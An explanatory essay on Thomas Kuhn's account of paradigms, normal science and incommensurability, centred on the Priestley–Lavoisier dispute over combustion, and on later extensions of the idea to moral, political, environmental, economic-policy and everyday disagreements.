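# Kuhn's paradigms as an explanation of persistent disagreement over basic assumptions

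## Kuhn's account of disagreement between scientists

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science. When he began, most people, including scientists, thought science grew as each generation added facts and corrected a few old errors. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that this view fails to describe the most important changes in science. Occasionally a scientific community gives up its basic theory, along with many of its concepts and standards, and during the change the two sides partly talk past each other. This need not be because either side is stupid or dishonest. They learned their science from different models, so they use words differently and care about different problems. Kuhn thought they even see different things when they look at the same apparatus.

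Other writers have borrowed this account to explain why intelligent people keep disagreeing about morals, politics, medicine and religion. Kuhn, however, was writing about the natural sciences. His thinking began when he noticed how rarely chemists and physicists argue over fundamentals, compared with the social scientists he had met. His theory therefore has to explain agreement as well as disagreement.

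### The dispute over combustion

Kuhn repeatedly returns to a 1770s dispute about what happens when things burn, between Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, and Antoine Lavoisier in Paris.

For most of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought all combustible things contained. In this theory, a burning log releases its phlogiston into the air, and so does a metal when strong heat turns it to powder. Chemists called the powder a calx, or earth, and considered it a simple substance. They considered the metal a compound of calx and phlogiston. Kuhn insists that the theory had real explanatory power. It accounted for the acids that form when sulphur or carbon burns, and for the decrease in the volume of air when something burns in a closed vessel. It also explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, because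 all metals were thought to contain phlogiston.

On 1 August 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury with a twelve-inch burning lens and collected the gas it gave off. His 1775 narrative, reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, records a series of surprises. A candle burned in the gas with a remarkably strong flame. He knew of one other gas that had this effect, a modified "nitrous air" (nitrous oxide, in modern terms), and thought the new gas was something similar. In March 1775 he tried the standard test for the goodness of air, mixing two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide and measuring how much the mixture shrank. It shrank about as much as common air would, so he concluded that the gas was common air. Then a mouse lived for half an hour in a quantity that should have lasted it a quarter of an hour. When he added more nitric oxide to the air the mouse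 had already breathed, the mixture shrank further than common air ever did. He settled on the name "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with less phlogiston than usual and therefore more room for what a flame or an animal gives off.

Priestley had described the experiment to Lavoisier in Paris in October 1774. Lavoisier already suspected that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere, and had said so in a sealed note left with the French Academy of Sciences in 1772. At Easter 1775 he told the Academy that the gas was air itself, entire but purer. He revised the paper before the Academy's journal printed it in 1778, and the revised *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle Which Combines with Metals* calls the gas the "healthiest and purest part of air". Between the two versions he had come to think of it as a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which he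 later named oxygen.

Lavoisier set out his general theory in a memoir of September 1777, included in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*. Whenever something burns, he wrote, it uses up pure air and gains weight in exact proportion to the air that disappears. The same holds when a metal turns to calx, so the calx is a compound of the metal and something from the air, and the metal is the simple body. Lavoisier had reversed the phlogiston chemists' view of which substance was simple and which was compound, while accepting nearly all of their laboratory results. Priestley, who lived until 1804, never accepted Lavoisier's theory.

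### Paradigms and normal science

Kuhn called what a trained chemist brings to such a question a "paradigm", and he used the word loosely. One sympathetic reader found that the book used it in at least twenty-two different ways. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced these to a broad sense and a narrow one.

In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share that explains why they understand each other so well and make such similar judgments. It includes laws and formulas, pictures of what the world contains, values such as accuracy, and model solutions to problems. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one of those model solutions. Kuhn renamed this an exemplar and thought it was the newest and least understood idea in the book.

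An exemplar is a concrete solved problem from which people learn how to tackle new ones. Kuhn gives the example of a physics student who understands a chapter perfectly but cannot do the exercises at the end. The student knows Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*. But the law takes the form *mg* = *m*(d²*s*/d*t*²) for a falling stone and *mg* sin *θ* = −*ml*(d²*θ*/d*t*²) for a simple pendulum, and a beginner cannot tell from the bare formula how to get from one to the other. The student overcomes this difficulty by seeing the new problem as like one already solved. After enough exercises, the student sees such likenesses at once, as everyone else in the profession does. Lavoisier's use of the balance became an exemplar for chemists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists it beside Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions.

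Two people who follow different written rules can compare the rules to find where they disagree, but people who have learned from examples to group things differently may have no such rules to compare. They may be unable to say in what respect the things they group together are similar, even though each sorts new cases quickly and confidently.

Once scientists share a paradigm, they can do what Kuhn calls normal science, which is research that solves puzzles within the paradigm without questioning it. Priestley found his gas during such work, a long survey of the "airs" that various solids give off. Kuhn chose the word "puzzle" because a scientist who fails to solve a normal problem discredits himself and not the theory, just as someone who cannot finish a crossword does not conclude that it has no solution. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's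 perigee (the nearest point of its orbit) was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 the French mathematician Clairaut showed that the error lay in the mathematics used to apply the law, not in the law itself. Kuhn defends this stubbornness because a community that reopened its foundations at every misfit would never push a theory far enough to discover where it fails.

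### Anomaly, crisis and revolution

An anomaly is a result that resists explanation within the accepted paradigm. Kuhn held that every paradigm faces some anomalies at all times, so we need to explain why a particular one comes to seem serious. The weight that metals gain on burning is a good example because it was known long before Lavoisier. A few Islamic chemists knew that some metals grow heavier when roasted. In the seventeenth century, several investigators inferred that the metal takes something up from the atmosphere, which is close to what Lavoisier said a hundred years later.

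Most chemists of the time saw no need for the inference. Reactions change a body's colour, texture and volume, so they saw no reason why reactions should not change its weight too. Not everyone took weight to measure how much matter a thing contains. The metals also seemed to be an exception, since wood and most other natural bodies grow lighter in the fire, as one would expect if something leaves them.

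These answers gradually became less convincing. Eighteenth-century chemists made the balance a standard tool and learned to trap the gases that earlier workers had let escape, so they found more and more cases of weight gain. As they absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation, they also began to insist that more weight must mean more matter. They could still save the phlogiston theory by supposing that phlogiston had negative weight, or that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left it. After Joseph Black distinguished "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) from common air in 1756, chemists identified more gases in quick succession, and each adjusted the theory to suit his own results. By the early 1770s, Kuhn writes, there were almost as many versions of it as there were chemists working on gases.

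For Kuhn, a crisis is a widespread loss of confidence that the paradigm can solve its own problems. Scientists try adjustments they would once have thought wild, and they start to argue about fundamentals. A crisis can pass if someone solves the problem by ordinary means, or the field may shelve the problem for a later generation with better tools. But if an incompatible rival replaces the old paradigm in whole or in part, the result is a scientific revolution, or paradigm shift. Kuhn argues that scientists do not abandon a paradigm merely because it is in trouble, since rejecting it without a replacement would mean they had stopped doing science. They choose between the old paradigm and its rival by comparing both with nature and with each other.

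The history does not fit this sequence neatly. Lavoisier deposited his sealed note less than a year after the first thorough study of weight in the phlogiston theory, and before Priestley's publications had shown how serious the problems with gases were. Kuhn acknowledged this, and in the postscript he described crisis as the usual prelude to a revolution but no longer as a necessary one.

### Incommensurability

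In geometry, two lengths are incommensurable when no unit, however small, measures both exactly. The side and diagonal of a square are the standard example. Kuhn applied the word to rival paradigms, which he thought lacked a common measure in three connected ways.

One source of disagreement is that scientists use the same words with different meanings. Lavoisier reclassified metals from compounds to elements, and calxes from elements to compounds. Both sides kept the word "element" but applied it to different things. The term "dephlogisticated air" is harder to translate, because Lavoisier's chemistry has no phlogiston for air to lose. Priestley and Lavoisier could point to the jar and agree that they were arguing about the gas in it, yet some of what Priestley said about the gas had no equivalent in Lavoisier's vocabulary. Philosophers call this semantic incommensurability. Kuhn thought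 that stipulating definitions would not have solved the problem, since chemists learn such words partly from examples and cannot fully state the criteria by which they apply them.

Rival paradigms also differ over which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them, a difference called methodological incommensurability. Before Lavoisier, chemists considered it part of their job to explain the qualities of substances, such as why some are acidic, some metallic and some combustible. Phlogiston theory explained why metals are alike. Lavoisier's theory could not, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count this failure against a theory. But his theory explained weight precisely. A chemist choosing between the two theories in 1780 was therefore also choosing between problems, and weighing substances could not settle whether weights mattered more than qualities.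 Chemists returned to the old question in the twentieth century and answered it with quantum mechanics, so it was not simply a bad question that science outgrew.

Perception is the most contentious of the three. Kuhn wrote that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley had seen dephlogisticated air and others had seen nothing, and that in some sense the two men worked in different worlds. He drew on psychology, including an experiment in which people misread trick playing cards, but allowed that such experiments were only suggestive about trained scientists. Priestley's narrative gives Kuhn some support. Priestley wrote that prejudice biases "even the perceptions of our senses", and he admitted to an instance of his own. When he first ran the nitric oxide test, the mixture turned a deeper red and shrank somewhat more than it would have with common air, but he took no notice because he was sure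 that no air could be better than common air. Within days, the mouse and later tests made him notice, and he reported them in terms that Lavoisier could use. The episode is good evidence that expectation delays observation, but much weaker evidence that the two men went on seeing different things. Kuhn conceded in the postscript that his talk of "seeing" was partly a metaphor that would eventually have to go.

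### Arguing in a circle

Kuhn uses the word "revolution" in his title because he sees a parallel between scientific and political change. He says political revolutions begin when part of a society comes to feel that existing institutions no longer deal with problems they helped to create. The revolutionaries want changes that those institutions forbid. Once people have divided into camps, ordinary politics cannot settle the dispute, because the camps disagree about the framework within which politics would settle it and recognise no higher one. They then resort to mass persuasion, and often to force.

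On Kuhn's account, scientists choosing between paradigms have to rely on persuasion, because the normal procedures for judging a scientific claim depend in part on a paradigm, and the paradigm is what they dispute. Each group therefore uses its own paradigm to defend it. A chemist who has learned to treat weights as decisive will favour Lavoisier's theory, while one who expects chemistry to explain qualities will favour phlogiston. Each paradigm more or less satisfies its own criteria and fails to meet a few of its rival's.

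Lavoisier had himself made a narrower charge of circularity. He complained that followers of Georg Ernst Stahl, who formulated the phlogiston theory, said that bodies burn because they contain the matter of fire, and when asked how they knew this, replied that the bodies burn. The criticism was fair, but Lavoisier still believed in the matter of fire. He thought it was in the air, as a subtle fluid that escapes as heat and light when the rest of the air combines with the burning body. He also argued for the fluid from the way solids melt and liquids turn to vapour, but he had not isolated it any more than Stahl's followers had isolated phlogiston. Chemists kept the fluid in their theories, calling it caloric, until the 1860s.

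Kuhn adds that circularity does not make an argument wrong or useless. Someone who assumes the new paradigm while defending it can still show a doubter what scientific work would be like for those who adopted it, and this may be very persuasive. But the argument cannot logically compel a person who does not accept that assumption, or even show them that the new view is probable, because the two sides share too few premises and values. Kuhn concludes that there is no higher standard than the assent of the relevant community.

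Kuhn's conclusion is stronger than some of his own examples warrant. In the early nineteenth century the French physicist Augustin Fresnel argued that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson, who at first opposed him, calculated that, if Fresnel were right, a bright spot should appear in the middle of a circular disk's shadow, which he thought absurd. Fresnel showed that the spot was there, and French resistance collapsed. Poisson could derive the prediction and recognise the result without accepting the wave theory. Kuhn replies that such cases are extremely rare, and that apparently decisive experiments usually come after most of the profession has changed its mind. Lavoisier, who had no such dramatic result, claimed to have solved the problems of weight and of the identity of gases, but Priestley replied, with great success at first, that the new theory could not account for all the gases that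 chemists were discovering.

### What Kuhn denied

Many philosophers read the book as an attack on the rationality of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers at the time generally took rationality to mean following rules, and Kuhn said that no rule dictates how scientists choose between theories. He protested for the rest of his life that he had been misread.

Kuhn held that incommensurable theories can still be compared. He argued that it makes good sense to ask which of two rivals fits the facts better, but little sense to ask whether a single theory fits them, since every important theory does so more or less. He noted that few contemporaries hesitated for more than a decade before deciding in favour of Lavoisier's account of combustion. In Kuhn's view, communication between the two sides never fails completely, because they share everyday language and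 most of their science. They can therefore find the words that cause the trouble and learn to translate, each describing in its own terms what the other would say. Translation is slow, and a person may follow the other side's reasoning without being persuaded, but it gives both sides material for argument.

Kuhn also denied that science is irrational. Scientists choose theories for reasons such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but these work as values, which two people can share and still weigh differently, so they can disagree without either having made a mistake. Kuhn saw an advantage in this, because differing judgements let a community spread its risks. Chemistry would have suffered if every chemist had abandoned phlogiston at the first anomaly, or if none ever had. He believed that science progresses, in that later theories solve more puzzles and solve them more precisely, but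 he rejected the idea that they come ever closer to the truth.

Kuhn was less consistent about how long a scientist can reasonably resist a new paradigm. In the original text, he says that lifelong resistance does not violate scientific standards. In the postscript, he says that once the arguments have piled up and the new view has overcome repeated challenges, only "blind stubbornness" can explain continued resistance. Both claims may be true of different stages of a dispute, but Kuhn gives no way to tell when one stage gives way to the next, and Priestley could be an example of either.

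In his later work, Kuhn narrowed the incommensurability thesis to differences in classification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Two theories sort the same objects into kinds that cut across each other, within schemes that do not allow kinds to overlap in that way. As a result, a small group of interdefined terms cannot be translated between the theories. On this version, Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed over "phlogiston", "element" and a few related words, but they could discuss the candle, the mouse and the measured volumes in a language they both understood.

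## How the account was extended to moral, political and everyday disputes

By the time Kuhn narrowed his thesis, writers in other fields had applied the original version well beyond the natural sciences. In *The Impact of The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the philosopher of science K. Brad Wray says Kuhn's book has been cited more than 135,000 times. He quotes the historian Frederic Holmes, who observed in the early 1980s that people were arguing about the book even in the arts and in political movements, where Kuhn had never imagined it would matter. Kuhn's former student John Heilbron later wrote that the book had made "paradigm shift" as common and as misused a metaphor as "quantum leap".

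Many of these readers took little more than the phrase. A smaller number took over the argument as well, or something close to it.

### The argument in five premises

The paradigm model of disagreement is the claim that ordinary disputes persist because the parties' foundational assumptions work as rival paradigms do in science. A foundational assumption is a belief, concept or standard that a person uses to judge other claims and seldom puts to the test. Most of the writers below use only part of the argument. In full, it runs as follows:

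1. People judge particular claims by means of foundational assumptions.
2. A person's foundational assumptions hang together as a system, so it is hard to give up one and keep the rest.
3. The system shapes what the person's words mean, what the person counts as evidence and what the person notices.
4. When two people have different systems, neither can therefore show the other to be wrong by standards that both accept.
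5. Their dispute therefore persists, even if neither of them is stupid or arguing in bad faith.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how people think, and evidence could support or undermine each of them. Premise 4 is supposed to follow from them, but it does not follow from them alone, because two people can differ in many of their assumptions and still share the one that matters for the question at hand, as Poisson and Fresnel did over the bright spot. The step to premise 5, from the lack of a shared standard to the persistence of the dispute, leaves out other reasons why people refuse to give way, such as pride or money. The argument does not imply that both sides are right, and Priestley, for example, was wrong about phlogiston, whatever we think of his reasons.

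An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Helen and her uncle Martin disagree about a herbal remedy he takes for a painful knee. Helen has found a trial in which doctors gave a randomly chosen half of the patients the remedy and the other half an identical-looking dummy. Both groups improved by the same amount, so she concludes that the remedy does not work. Martin replies that herbalists have prescribed it for generations and that his knee got better within a fortnight.

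Helen relies on her trust in controlled trials, and Martin on his trust in tradition and in how the individual patient responds (premise 1). Each kind of trust goes with other beliefs (premise 2). Helen thinks knee pain comes and goes, and that people tend to start a treatment when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Martin thinks patients differ too much for an average to apply to his own knee, and that people would have dropped a useless remedy long ago.

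They also use "works" differently. Helen means the remedy does better than a placebo across many patients, while Martin means a patient who takes it recovers. Martin counts his fortnight as strong evidence, but Helen gives it almost no weight. He remembers the mornings when he climbed the stairs easily, and she remembers the bad week in March (premise 3). Helen could look for a larger trial, but Martin already doubts that such trials can answer his question. If Martin introduced her to a neighbour who had recovered, she would explain the neighbour's recovery as she explained his (premise 4). A year later they are still arguing, although both are sensible people who want the knee to get better (premise 5).

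The example fits the model by design, so it is not evidence that real disputes work this way. It also leaves out much that real relatives would share. Martin might take an antibiotic because it had done well in trials, and Helen might trust her grandmother's cough syrup.

### Politics and morals

Political scientists took up Kuhn's ideas early, at first to ask whether their own discipline had a paradigm. The American theorist Sheldon Wolin went further in a 1968 essay, "Paradigms and Political Theories". He compared thinkers such as Plato and Hobbes to the founders of scientific paradigms, and suggested regarding a political society itself as a paradigm in operation, with laws, institutions and beliefs that support one another.

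Wolin discussed Kuhn by name, but he was writing about the history of political thought, not quarrels between citizens. In *Political Theory as a Vocation* (1969), he described recent changes in political science as a revolution in techniques for collecting and assessing data, and denied that they amounted to a new theoretical paradigm. Few colleagues seem to have taken up his suggestion, which *Beyond postmodernism*, a later essay on the crisis of political science, describes as long ignored.

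Kuhn had compared scientific revolutions to political ones, so Wolin was applying the comparison back to politics. But Gilman, an American historian, remarks in an online discussion of Kuhn that popular sovereignty did not replace the divine right of kings by being a more accurate model of the world. We judge between political regimes largely by what we think a regime ought to do. This makes premise 4 more plausible in politics than in chemistry, where Priestley and Lavoisier could at least test the same gas. It also weakens the parallel with science, since people who reject a regime on principle have not found an anomaly in Kuhn's sense.

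The best-known application to morals is *After Virtue* (1981), by the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He began by observing that modern moral arguments, such as those over war, abortion and economic justice, never seem to end. The parties repeat themselves or break off in disgust. As Mark Mitchell notes in the chapter *Alasdair MacIntyre’s Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, MacIntyre called these arguments "incommensurable", invoking Kuhn's term.

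In the dispute over economic justice, one side argues that justice requires equal opportunity, which in turn requires equal access to education and health care. On this view, the better-off must give up a good part of their wealth to pay for that access. This side also argues that private schools and medical practices should be abolished, because they let some people buy advantages that others cannot have.

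The other side argues that people have a right to do as they wish as long as they hurt no one else. They may therefore make whatever agreements they choose and keep what they gain, whether through effort or luck of birth. On this view, private schools and private practices are legitimate, and only the market should regulate them.

Each conclusion follows well enough from its starting point, so neither side can win by finding a mistake in the other's logic. They would have to settle whether equal opportunity matters more than the freedom to make agreements, and MacIntyre held that modern people have no shared standard for doing so. These points are almost identical to premises 1 and 4.

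But MacIntyre's explanation of how people got into this position does not fit premise 2. He asks us to imagine a society that turns against science and destroys nearly all of it. Generations later, people recover some of the pages and terms and try to use them without knowing the theories they came from. He thought modern moral language was in the same state. Europeans had once shared a broadly Christian outlook in which human beings had a definite nature and purpose, and moral rules told them how to fulfil that purpose. Early modern thinkers gave up the idea of a purpose but kept the rules. On his view, people now argue with what a New York Review of Books summary of the book calls "uprooted fragments of once vital ethical traditions".

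Priestley and Lavoisier each had a working system of chemistry, whereas MacIntyre describes people in moral disputes as holding only fragments of different systems that have been lost. This matters for the paradigm model's explanation of persistent disagreement, because people should find it fairly easy to drop a fragment when little else they believe depends on it.

Premise 5 does not fit comfortably either. MacIntyre thought that modern moral debate had come to resemble emotivism, the doctrine that moral judgements only express preferences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he believed that people use moral language to manipulate one another's attitudes and choices, while its objective tone hides how arbitrary their own choices are. Someone who does this is not arguing entirely in good faith, even if they do not realise it.

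MacIntyre's history raises another difficulty for the model. Hume, Kant and Kierkegaard agreed on much of ordinary morality, including truth-telling and justice, although Hume based it on the passions, Kant on reason and Kierkegaard on a bare choice. If people with different foundations can reach the same moral conclusions, a difference in foundations is not enough to produce a dispute. Some other factor must explain why people disagree about private schools but not about whether lying is wrong.

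MacIntyre defended the existence of incommensurability against the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that the notion made sense. But he also believed that there were rational ways of overcoming it, as Fuller explains in *Incommensurability*. In 1985, Robert Fogelin took a bleaker view of some disputes, which he called deep disagreements.

### Environmental disputes

Wolin and MacIntyre worked from texts, but the British sociologist Stephen Cotgrove used a questionnaire to look for rival paradigms. He published the results in *Catastrophe or Cornucopia* (1982). He chose groups he expected to disagree: environmentalists, nature conservationists, industrialists, trade union officials and members of the public. The samples ranged from about 220 industrialists to about 530 members of the public.

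Cotgrove formed three scales from the answers to twenty questions about environmental dangers. Other scales measured values, such as whether people cared more about a stable economy or about a less impersonal society in which they had more say. Sociologists call the second preference post-material. Cotgrove sorted the scores on each scale into low, medium and high. The table gives the percentage of each group that scored high, using figures reproduced in Dennis Morgan's *The Nature and Structure of Attitudes Towards the Environment* (1992).

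| Scale | Environmentalists | Nature conservationists | Industrialists | Trade union officials | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of environmental damage | 50 | 43 | 8 | 20 | 36 |
| Concern about shortages | 57 | 33 | 18 | 37 | 30 |
| Concern to protect nature | 91 | 90 | 40 | 54 | 66 |
| Post-material values | 21 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Opposition to economic individualism | 33 | 5 | 1 | 27 | 5 |
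| Opposition to industrial society | 41 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Opposition to science and technology | 17 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Cotgrove concluded that environmentalists and industrialists disagreed on almost every issue, from the creation of wealth to the value of science. Using Kuhn's word, he called their outlooks "social paradigms". He thought of them as intellectual maps that guide what people perceive, so that the same evidence of pollution means different things to an environmentalist and an industrialist.

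The two groups differ, but the other groups make it harder to see two complete systems. Nature conservationists were as keen to protect nature as the environmentalists were, but half of them scored low on opposition to economic individualism, compared with 11 per cent of environmentalists. Trade union officials scored close to the environmentalists on that scale but were about as favourable to science as the public. Both groups had taken parts of each outlook, which should be difficult if premise 2 is right. The two main camps also had some common ground, as 58 per cent of environmentalists and 65 per cent of industrialists scored in the middle on opposition to industrial society.

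Cotgrove also found that 64 per cent of the environmentalists worked outside the market sector, compared with 24 per cent of the industrialists and 42 per cent of the public. He thought such work distanced people from the institutions of industrial capitalism and so helped form their values. He may be right, but the figures would look much the same if people simply favoured the arrangements that suited their jobs.

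Morgan repeated parts of the survey in New Zealand about ten years later. The contrasts between groups were broadly similar, but more manufacturers showed high environmental concern (31 per cent) than low (15 per cent). Only 13 manufacturers answered, so this result means little by itself. Among the 291 people in his general population sample, the outlook that puts nature first and the one that relies on industry and technology were independent of each other, so someone could hold a good deal of both. The two outlooks were more opposed among environmentalists, officials and manufacturers, a pattern that Morgan says usually appears when an issue is extremely important to the people answering. The paradigm model may therefore describe activists better than the general public.

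Like Cotgrove, the American sociologists William Catton and Riley Dunlap had borrowed the word "paradigm", which they used to criticise their own discipline for neglecting the natural environment. However, Jermier (2008) observes in *Deep Subjectivity in Sociology and Organizational Studies* that it is not clear Kuhn meant the notion for the social sciences at all. Andrew Hoffman of the University of Michigan asked a similar question about climate change, but instead of Kuhn he used the theory of framing, which sociologists had developed to study social movements. He left open how far the two camps were competing and how far they were talking past each other. Social Science Space's *Talking Past Each Other?* (2011) reprints the abstract of his study, which drew on almost 800 opinion pieces and on observations at the largest American conference of climate sceptics.

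### Economic and social policy

The political scientist Peter Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, followed Kuhn more closely than any of these writers. He studied economic policy in Britain between 1970 and 1989, when governments moved from Keynesian to monetarist ideas. Keynesians thought a government should manage total spending in the economy, above all to prevent unemployment. Monetarists thought the priority should be controlling inflation, by limiting the growth of the money supply.

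Hall argued that policymakers work within a "framework of ideas and standards", which he called a policy paradigm. It defines their goals, the instruments they can use and even the kind of problem they face. Policymakers absorb it along with the terms they use at work, and take so much of it for granted that they rarely examine it as a whole. Hall's account is very close to premises 1 to 3, and he cites Kuhn for the comparison.

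Hall distinguished three kinds of policy change. In first-order change, a government alters the setting of an instrument it already uses, as when it raises the old-age pension. In second-order change, it adopts a new instrument for the same goals, as Britain did in 1976 when it introduced "cash limits" to control public spending. In third-order change, it changes its goals as well as its instruments and their settings. Hall's example was the move to monetarism. He compared the first two kinds to Kuhn's normal science and the third to a paradigm shift.

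Hall's version of premise 4 is that paradigms are "by definition never fully commensurable in scientific or technical terms". Each paradigm has its own account of how the economy works, so supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on a body of data that would decide between them. Hall inferred that the outcome of the dispute depends partly on power and position. Politicians have to decide which experts to trust, and the old experts gradually lose their authority because of policy failures.

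By using the words "by definition", Hall assumed incommensurability from the outset instead of finding it in the British case. Keynesians and monetarists could both read the inflation and unemployment figures, and whether those figures gave them enough common ground is a historical question that a definition cannot answer. The case is also an odd choice for explaining persistent disagreement, since British policy changed within two decades. It better explains how a policy dispute can end without either side refuting the other.

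Martin Carstensen and Matthijs later argued in *Of Paradigms and Power* that policy paradigms are much more flexible than Hall had suggested, and that we should study disputes over ideas within paradigms as well as between them. Michael Oliver and Hugh Pemberton reach a similar conclusion in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, a study that starts in the 1930s. They find that British governments substantially revised the Keynesian framework in the 1960s, before it collapsed in the 1970s, so a paradigm can fail without being replaced wholesale. If officials can replace parts of a framework and keep the rest, its parts depend on one another less than premise 2 requires.

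Mark Blyth makes a different criticism in *Paradigms and Paradox*, arguing that Hall combined two incompatible accounts of learning. He calls the first Bayesian, in which people revise their ideas as evidence comes in, and the second constructivist, in which people's ideas and their struggles over authority determine what the evidence means. Blyth thinks the global financial crisis favours the second account, because under the first it should have produced a third-order change and it did not. This gives some support to premise 3, but a policy can also survive a crisis because powerful people benefit from it.

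Donald Schön and Martin Rein extended Kuhn's idea to social policy in *Frame Reflection* (1994). They distinguished policy disagreements, which people can settle by examining the facts, from policy controversies, which they cannot. In a controversy, each side has its own frame, an underlying structure of belief and perception that shapes which facts it selects and how it interprets them. One of their cases was homelessness in Massachusetts. An official who sees homelessness as a shortage of cheap housing will collect figures on rents, while one who sees it as a failure of psychiatric care will count hospital beds.

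Schön and Rein rely on premises 1, 3 and 4, and their distinction resembles Kuhn's between normal science and revolution. But they were more hopeful than the model suggests, because they believed that people working on a policy can notice and revise their own frames as they work.

### Versions for general readers

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the argument to a wider audience in 2019, when he reviewed Kuhn's book on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Many of the examples in *Book Review* are his own, and the main one is a dispute between an Aristotelian and a utilitarian. The Aristotelian talks about the *telos* of an embryo, the end towards which it naturally develops. The utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce, wonders what a *telos* is and why anyone would think an embryo had one. They can argue only by going back to first principles, which Alexander says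 never works.

Alexander uses the same pair to illustrate Kuhn's point that paradigms differ in the problems they try to solve. Utilitarians are good at dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, whereas Aristotle was more interested in what justice is. In Sophocles' play, Antigone is torn between obeying her uncle, who has forbidden her brother's burial, and honouring her brother. Alexander jokes that a utilitarian would want to know whether she could ignore the family squabble and cure typhus. To win the argument, the utilitarian would have to persuade an ancient Greek to stop caring about most of the problems he cares about.

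Aristotle's standards of explanation also differed from later ones. He could explain the growth of a tree by saying that growing is in its nature, but Descartes and his followers did not count this as an explanation.

Alexander's examples use premises 1, 3 and 4, which he openly takes from Kuhn. He reads Kuhn as doubting that there are facts independent of any paradigm, because a medieval astronomer who heard that the earth goes round the sun would have understood something quite different from what we understand. Alexander disagrees, arguing that a true statement may confuse someone who has many false beliefs but is still true. His objection is compatible with the paradigm model, which explains why people fail to convince each other, even if one of them is right.

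In a companion piece on Slate Star Codex, *Paradigms All The Way Down*, Alexander sets the idea out as a chart. One row lists a scientist's paradigm, the anomalies that conflict with it and the data. The row for public discourse lists ideology, cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) and facts. Alexander argues that when someone changes religion or political party, tension builds until their old categories give way, much as in a Kuhnian paradigm shift. The change does not look like the result of an opponent refuting one of their facts. He suspects the pattern is so common because it comes from basic methods the brain uses for almost everything, although he had doubts about finding paradigms everywhere.

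Another row of the chart shows why the parallels need care. It pairs a paradigm with a prior, which in probability theory is how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. The rule for taking account of the evidence is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that Martin thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that his remedy works, and Helen thinks they are 1 to 4. They agree that a trial like Helen's is sixteen times likelier to find no benefit if the remedy is useless, so the ratio is 1/16. After the trial, Martin's odds fall to 1 to 4 and Helen's to 1 to 64. They began on opposite sides, and one result has put them on the same side.

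The dispute continues if Martin thinks the trial would probably have found no benefit even if the remedy worked for people like him. His ratio is then close to 1, and his odds stay close to 4 to 1. Different starting beliefs are therefore not enough for premise 4. The two sides must also disagree about what the evidence shows, which premise 3 adds.

Raymond Arnold's essay *Noticing Frame Differences*, also from 2019, makes a similar argument without mentioning Kuhn. Arnold, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that when a disagreement survives a long conversation in good faith, the parties may have different frames, or ways of seeing, thinking or communicating. His argument expresses premises 1, 3 and 5 in everyday language. Other writers on the forum were still linking to the essay in January 2026.

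Arnold's frames include much that is not a foundational assumption. In one of his examples, a manager named Erica and her subordinate Frank argue about whether Frank's project makes money for the company. They are using the financial arguments to bargain over status and pay, though a bystander might think they were reasoning badly about finance. In another example, a man named Dwight refuses to discuss becoming a programmer because his father always pushed him towards it. These disputes could last for years between people who shared every standard of evidence. Someone who wants to use the paradigm model has to rule out such causes first. This can be hard from the outside, because Erica and Frank may sincerely believe what they are saying.

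A long written debate about the future of technology between the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky prompted the essay. As far as Arnold could tell, neither changed his mind much. Hanson approached the subject through economics, and Yudkowsky through a theory of optimisation. They also argued differently. Yudkowsky wanted to go through the premises in order and settle each disagreement as it came up, while Hanson preferred to wait for the main point and challenge only what mattered to it. Yet each could describe the difference in terms the other understood, so their methods were not hidden from them in the way Kuhn thought a scientist's exemplars often are.

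Arnold thinks that subtler differences can cause more trouble, because people who share a broad frame expect to understand each other. He imagines Alice and Bob, who both want to work out how something functions, comparing their explanations part by part. They use the same name for one part but mean slightly different things by it. When Bob finds that Alice's idea does not fit into his own explanation, he may decide that she is crazy.

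## Different meanings for the same words

The paradigm model works only if misunderstandings like Alice and Bob's are common in ordinary disputes and hard to correct. In his later work, Kuhn tried to say exactly when a difference of meaning creates a real barrier.

### The no-overlap principle

Two vocabularies are semantically incommensurable when they use the same words for differently drawn categories, so that some statements in one have no equivalent in the other. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, limited the idea to kind terms, which are roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an", such as "dog" and "planet". Under what he called the no-overlap principle, two kind terms cannot apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. A dog can also be a mammal, but not a cat. If someone found a creature that was both a dog and a cat, people would have to redraw part of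 the classification rather than just add a new word, as Kuhn suggests a creature like the duck-billed platypus might require.

His main example is "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets were the bodies that wander across the sky as they circle the earth: the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. In Copernicus's astronomy, they were the bodies that circle the sun, so the earth joined the list, and the sun and moon left it. The two lists share five bodies, but each also has members that the other lacks.

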